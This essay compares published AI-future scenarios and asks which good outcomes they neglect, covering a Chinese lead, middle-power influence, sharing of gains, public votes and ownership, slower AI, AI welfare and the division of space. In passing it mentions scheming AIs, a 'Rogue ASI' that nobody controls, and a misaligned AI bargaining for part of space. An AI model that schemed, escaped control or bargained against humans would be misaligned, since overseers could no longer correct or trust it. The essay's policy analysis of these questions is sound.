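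The title is partly ironic. A few licensed firms dominate the market, unemployment rises where workers have little protection, and a hostile country blackmails two researchers into revealing trade secrets. The treaty also comes after scientists have solved the problem of scheming AIs, so the diplomats never have to keep the peace while it remains unsolved. In the scenario's other ending, "Unstable Pause", scientists don't solve the problem. The ban on releasing models makes a solution less likely, because academics and foreign safety institutes can't study the systems they are trying to align. By 2031 both governments are using AI researchers in closed facilities to get ahead of each other.

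### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people from the security services, AI research and the AI industry met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* sets out the scenarios and summarises what participants said about them.

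The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for how many actors lead the field. They picked five of the 30 resulting futures. In "AI Stall", the technology hardly improves after 2026 but spreads everywhere. In "Precarious Precipice", AI stops just short of AGI, and a single breakthrough could start the race again. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence. Several rivals control it in "Hypercompetition", one actor controls it in "Hyperpower", and nobody controls it in "Rogue ASI".

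The organisers chose these five scenarios mainly to expose dangers that governments neglect, so it isn't surprising that few end well. Cass-Beggs and da Mota define success largely as governments avoiding catastrophic misuse, war, tyranny and loss of control while still getting the benefits of AI. They would let nobody build AGI or superintelligence until the risk to the world had been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. They distinguish measures that would help in most futures from costlier ones that would help in only one, and would begin both now.

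Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to describing a good ending in a footnote to "Precarious Precipice". Governments could deliberately hold AI just below AGI through a worldwide ban on going further. They think such a plateau would be hard to maintain, but that if it held, the world could be very prosperous and much safer than if progress had merely stalled and might resume at any moment.

In another footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that elections and courts may not be enough to prevent tyranny by a faction that controls both a superintelligence and an army. They suggest placing the superintelligence under an organisation whose members include rival military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to seize it. On this argument, even citizens of a stable democracy might be safer if their own government did not control the AI alone. They list joint control among the versions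 of "Hyperpower" but don't write a story about it.

### Seven futures, checked

| Future | Closest ending in the other scenarios | Özcan and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|
| China leads and others find it tolerable | Shown as bad in RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" | Absent | Shown as bad |
| Middle powers shape the outcome | Mentioned in passing in *AI 2027*, where European leaders call for a pause | Shown as good in "Licensed Utopia" | Mentioned in passing |
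| Countries share the gains equally | *AI 2040* has much larger dividends for Americans | Shown as good in part, through a shared AI tax | Mentioned in passing |
| The public votes on building superintelligence | *AI 2027* has an election after superintelligence exists | Absent | Mentioned in passing, as consultation |
| The public owns AI companies and can hold them to account | RAND's "The New '90s" has government control | Mentioned in passing, as public hosting of models | Mentioned in passing, as democratic state control |
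| AI spreads slowly, without superintelligence | Plan S of *AI 2040* lets people use existing AI | Shown as good in "A Bright Winter" | Mixed in "AI Stall"; a footnote favours a deliberate plateau |
| The future is also good for AIs | A misaligned AI bargains for part of space in *AI 2027* | Mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing |

### A China that others could live with

One group at the Ottawa workshop discussed a future in which only China has superintelligence. The group identified no benefits, and some members called this future "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The group expected worldwide surveillance, the annexation of Taiwan and perhaps a third world war. Another group, which considered sole American control, feared a nuclear first strike by a rival, a military coup in the United States and few benefits for ordinary people. But some of its members could imagine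 the AI solving the world's problems.

Participants said this difference exists partly because the United States is Canada's ally and shares its values. Someone asked what would happen if American politics changed and the alliance weakened. The answer was that Canada should hope to be on good terms with the United States when superintelligence arrived. That gives a Canadian official a reason to prefer an American lead, but it would mean little to an official in Pakistan or Brazil.

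The Chinese government describes a good outcome as one in which every country has access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, proposes that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and calls for human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. On this account, the outcome is good if no country can deny the technology to another and each government decides how to regulate it at home.

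These principles serve Chinese interests as much as Anthropic's good ending serves Anthropic's. They would rule out American export controls and leave the Communist Party free to use AI against dissidents. They also don't settle what should happen if one country gets close to superintelligence. Still, a government that can't buy advanced chips or build its own models might prefer them to an American plan to grant access selectively.

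Özcan and colleagues show how that preference could develop, though none of their ten endings has China in the lead. In their fastest scenario, relations between Europe and the United States break down. The fictional Chinese company UnboundAI consults European officials before it publishes two versions of a superintelligent model for anyone to download. The Europeans accept the risk because they fear American dominance more. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing later disapproves, so it depends less on China than one that rents access. In the story, terrorists also download the model and use it to design a virus.

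Scenario writers evidently find a Chinese lead plausible, since they keep writing frightening versions of it. Some have a substantive reason to doubt it could be tolerable, because AI would make repression much easier. But many other governments already live with Chinese power and would have reasons to bargain over the terms of a Chinese lead. Texts written for American and Canadian officials leave that bargaining out, and I suspect the omission has more to do with their readers' loyalties than with any argument about what China would do.

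### Influence for the countries in between

Alexander, explaining Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, writes that all the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Those states presumably include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their obedience makes Plan A easier, because the American and Chinese governments can settle the matter between themselves. But they could instead use their place in the supply chain to demand a say.

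Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that democracies other than the United States could build up their part of the chip supply chain, or that many countries could develop AGI in a joint project. Its reason is that even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needs people to work or fight. The essay also warns that these steps could contribute to an international arms race.

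In "Multipolar World", Özcan and colleagues imagine countries gaining influence in a different way, by monitoring an agreement between the United States and China. China blockades Taiwan in 2028 and threatens nuclear escalation unless the United States halts its secret AI programme. Both sides agree to pause some military AI, but neither can check what the other is doing. The European Union and several neutral countries offer to help, and station auditors in data centres and chip factories. Every new crisis gives the two powers a reason to expand the auditors' authority. By early 2029 the Europeans argue that they can't monitor systems they don't understand, and get permission to build advanced AI of their own under joint American and Chinese supervision.

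Few people would choose this ending. Governments restrict commercial AI so heavily that markets crash, and everyone lives with the threat of war. But the Europeans gain a useful role even without the best models, because the rivals distrust each other more than they distrust the inspectors. Outsiders could play a similar role in Plan A, whose critics complain that nobody has decided who would settle disputes over the rules.

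In "Licensed Utopia" the middle powers act earlier and do better. Britain revives the AI summits and hosts a global institute for AI security, and the European Commission promises 35% of the computing power in its new data centres to safety research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a broadly similar proposal, that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements for them to join later.

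Alexander's remark about leashes suggests that he considered these countries and judged them too weak to matter. That is a serious argument, because Washington has made allies comply with export controls before. But Europeans and Canadians wrote the scenarios in which smaller powers matter. They may be flattering their own governments, or may have looked harder for ways those governments could help.

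### An equal share of the money

The tax in "Licensed Utopia" comes closer to equal sharing than anything else in these endings, but it still falls short. Suppose the licensed companies had $10 trillion a year of taxable income and the treaty covered the whole world. A 25% tax would raise $2.5 trillion and leave the companies' owners with $7.5 trillion. If governments divided the revenue by population alone, each person would get about $300, which would be a large sum for the world's poorest people but a small one for an American.

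Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered the question, since they give figures for dividing compute and robots between the United States, China and everyone else. According to a critic who agrees with them on this point, they regard massive redistribution as politically infeasible. So they appear to have left out equal sharing because they expected American readers to reject it. A president would indeed have difficulty persuading voters to give up most of a fortune that American companies had made. But a recommendation can include unpopular measures, and Plan A already recommends that the United States give up its lead in algorithms.

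### Votes and public ownership

Neither Özcan and colleagues nor Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a public vote on whether to build superintelligence, which would have to come before the race was over. In *AI 2027* Americans vote on who should control superintelligence, but by then it has existed for months and is helping to manage public opinion. In "Licensed Utopia" governments vote, not the public. In "The Cognitive Revolution", the better ending of the fastest scenario, humanity resolves to decide what kind of future it wants before committing itself, but only after AIs have taken over most decisions.

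Cass-Beggs and da Mota do suggest where a vote could fit. They separate the scientific question of how risky a proposed system is from the political question of how much risk society should accept in return for the benefits. Scientists would answer the first, and governments would consult citizens on the second. A government could go further and hold a referendum on, say, whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

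A national referendum would leave people in other countries bearing the same risk without a vote. Voters who said no would also want to know whether a rival would go ahead anyway. Holding votes in several countries at once, tied to an agreement that takes effect only if all of them pass, could address both problems. There is some precedent, since governments sometimes make treaties conditional on referendums. Scenario writers may leave this out because they tend to set their stories inside companies and government offices, where the public appears as protesters or as people to reassure.

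These texts contain a stronger case for public ownership than their authors make. In "Silicon Blackmail", one of Özcan and colleagues' darker endings, three American companies have about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to limit their use of data, they threaten to leave, and the EU backs down. They do the same to American states that want to test AI for bias. Elections continue, but politicians avoid passing laws that the companies might punish.

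A government could remove that threat by owning the models. In "Licensed Utopia" the European Union proposes to keep them in secure public facilities and let companies use them only through an interface. The companies object that this would stop innovation, and the story ends during negotiations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to bring AI companies under democratic control before any company builds superintelligence and can control the government.

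State control alone doesn't make AI accountable. The workshop's organisers describe rival governments whose executives run superintelligence through the armed forces, with whatever checks each country already had. Accountable ownership would need more, such as managers whom a legislature can dismiss, public accounts and perhaps a dividend for every citizen. Several security writers put AI in the hands of the US government, so they can't think government control is too radical for their readers. They seem to have spent less time on how anybody would then restrain that government.

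### Slower AI, and AIs that matter

Slow progress is the least neglected of the seven futures. Sullivan and Feldman include it in half of their worlds, and Plan S would produce something like it by law. The AI Futures Project has not written an ending like "A Bright Winter" because its members think rapid progress is much more likely. Alexander has said that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and his proposals don't really matter.

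One of his readers asked whether preparing for superintelligence could do harm if it doesn't come. Under Plan A, the world would then have a large system of inspections and limits for a danger that never appeared. That might still be justified as a precaution, depending on how easily governments could dismantle the system.

The interests of AIs get little attention anywhere. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that a superintelligence might be able to develop conscious experience, and that people would then have to ask whether its suffering counted. They leave that question outside their exercise, but they evidently think the lives of some AIs could have value. They write that if a rogue superintelligence has no experiences, its spread through the galaxy could be worthless from a human point of view, and that it might prevent the creation of more valuable AIs that do have them.

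In "The Cognitive Revolution", by Özcan and colleagues, some countries grant AIs formal rights, and children grow up thinking of them as creatures. Many of the AIs enjoy solving mathematical problems for their own sake. This sometimes takes resources that people wanted, but human life still gets healthier and richer. "The Cognitive Revolution" doesn't explain what the rights are or who enforces them.

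Whether AIs have experiences would be an awkward question for Plan A, which keeps vast numbers of highly capable AIs working under guard for years. This would be sensible engineering if they had no experiences, but if they did, it might be forced labour on an enormous scale, and slowing down would prolong it. Taking this possibility seriously would mean spending some of the decade finding out which AIs, if any, can suffer. Cass-Beggs and da Mota considered the problem and postponed it, perhaps because security officials would find it a strange item on their agenda.

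### Permanent property in space

The epilogue of *AI 2040* is set after the handover, when people can settle other galaxies. Everybody alive receives a claim to roughly one ten-billionth of the reachable universe and may sell it for assets on Earth. Some people sell, some buy, and a few end up owning many galaxies. Rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere. Alexander says the team moved this material out of the main scenario partly because it worried about how readers in Washington would react.

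In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one reader reasonably questioned who such scenarios are for. The reader said that politicians neither know nor care about "acausal trade", a speculative theory about cooperation between parties that can't communicate.

A critic of the epilogue objects that it would turn the wealth people happen to have when AGI arrives into permanent property. Everyone would be rich by today's standards, but the critic does not find this reassuring. A second mansion adds little to a good life, but in the distant future usable energy may determine how long a person can live, so somebody with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. The critic compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few men took control.

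If people believe that AGI's arrival will fix their place in the distribution, they also have a reason to take as much as they can beforehand and to oppose safety rules that would delay their gains. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recognise a version of this danger in a supplement on space. They also suggest reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the critic expects people to learn to fake altruism.

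Another reader doubts that ownership would become so concentrated, because if everyone holds a ten-billionth of the universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That would be true if people knew what their claims were worth. But Russians who sold their shares cheaply often didn't know what the shares were worth, and a claim on a distant galaxy is far harder to value.

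The supplement already discusses two partial remedies, which are to impose a waiting period before anyone may sell and to release the resources in stages, such as a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. With staged release, today's rich could at first buy no more than a tenth of the total. The critic would go further and either forbid sales altogether, as many countries do with human organs, or allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years and leave the rest for later generations to distribute. If stars were evenly spread, that first sphere would contain a thousandth of what lies within 10,000 light-years. People might then copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, so the critic suggests counting all of a person's copies as one person.

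A member of the team told another reader that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to trustworthy AIs, and that the epilogue is an attempt to picture what the AIs might come up with. That makes the details less important, though readers can hardly judge a recommended future without them. The critic, who ranks Plan A among the best 5% of futures to expect, mainly fears that it will make permanent inequality seem acceptable.

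The second criticism is that a permanent division of the universe has to satisfy the governments strong enough to wreck it, some of which are dictatorships. Giving claims to individuals would not solve this, because a ruler could order his subjects to sign theirs over to him. If AIs then enforced every contract and blocked every coup, as in Alexander's account of the handover, the ruler's share might never pass to anyone else. Past dictatorships ended when the dictator died, lost a war or lost the loyalty of his guards, but advanced medicine and obedient machines might prevent all three.

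Readers of the announcement have argued over a similar case, religious fanatics. One reader didn't want to give them large parts of the universe. Another expected some believers to tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and others to do the same to show loyalty. Defenders of the plan replied that religious toleration has worked better than religious war, and that few creeds stay the same for a few thousand years. One defender suggested adding a right to leave.

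Toleration works well for a sect whose members can leave. It helps much less under a dictator, who can close the border and use AI to prevent the slow changes that used to weaken old regimes. His subjects would need a right to leave with their own share of the resources, enforced by someone outside the country. A dictator who understood that clause might refuse to sign the agreement, and the other governments would have to decide whether to drop the clause or risk a war.

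Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* points to a way to postpone that choice, by delaying decisions about space and making new arrangements for governing the world explicitly temporary. A dictator would then hold his share only until the arrangement expired. But every government would also know when the next negotiation was due, and would have good reason to be as strong as possible by then.
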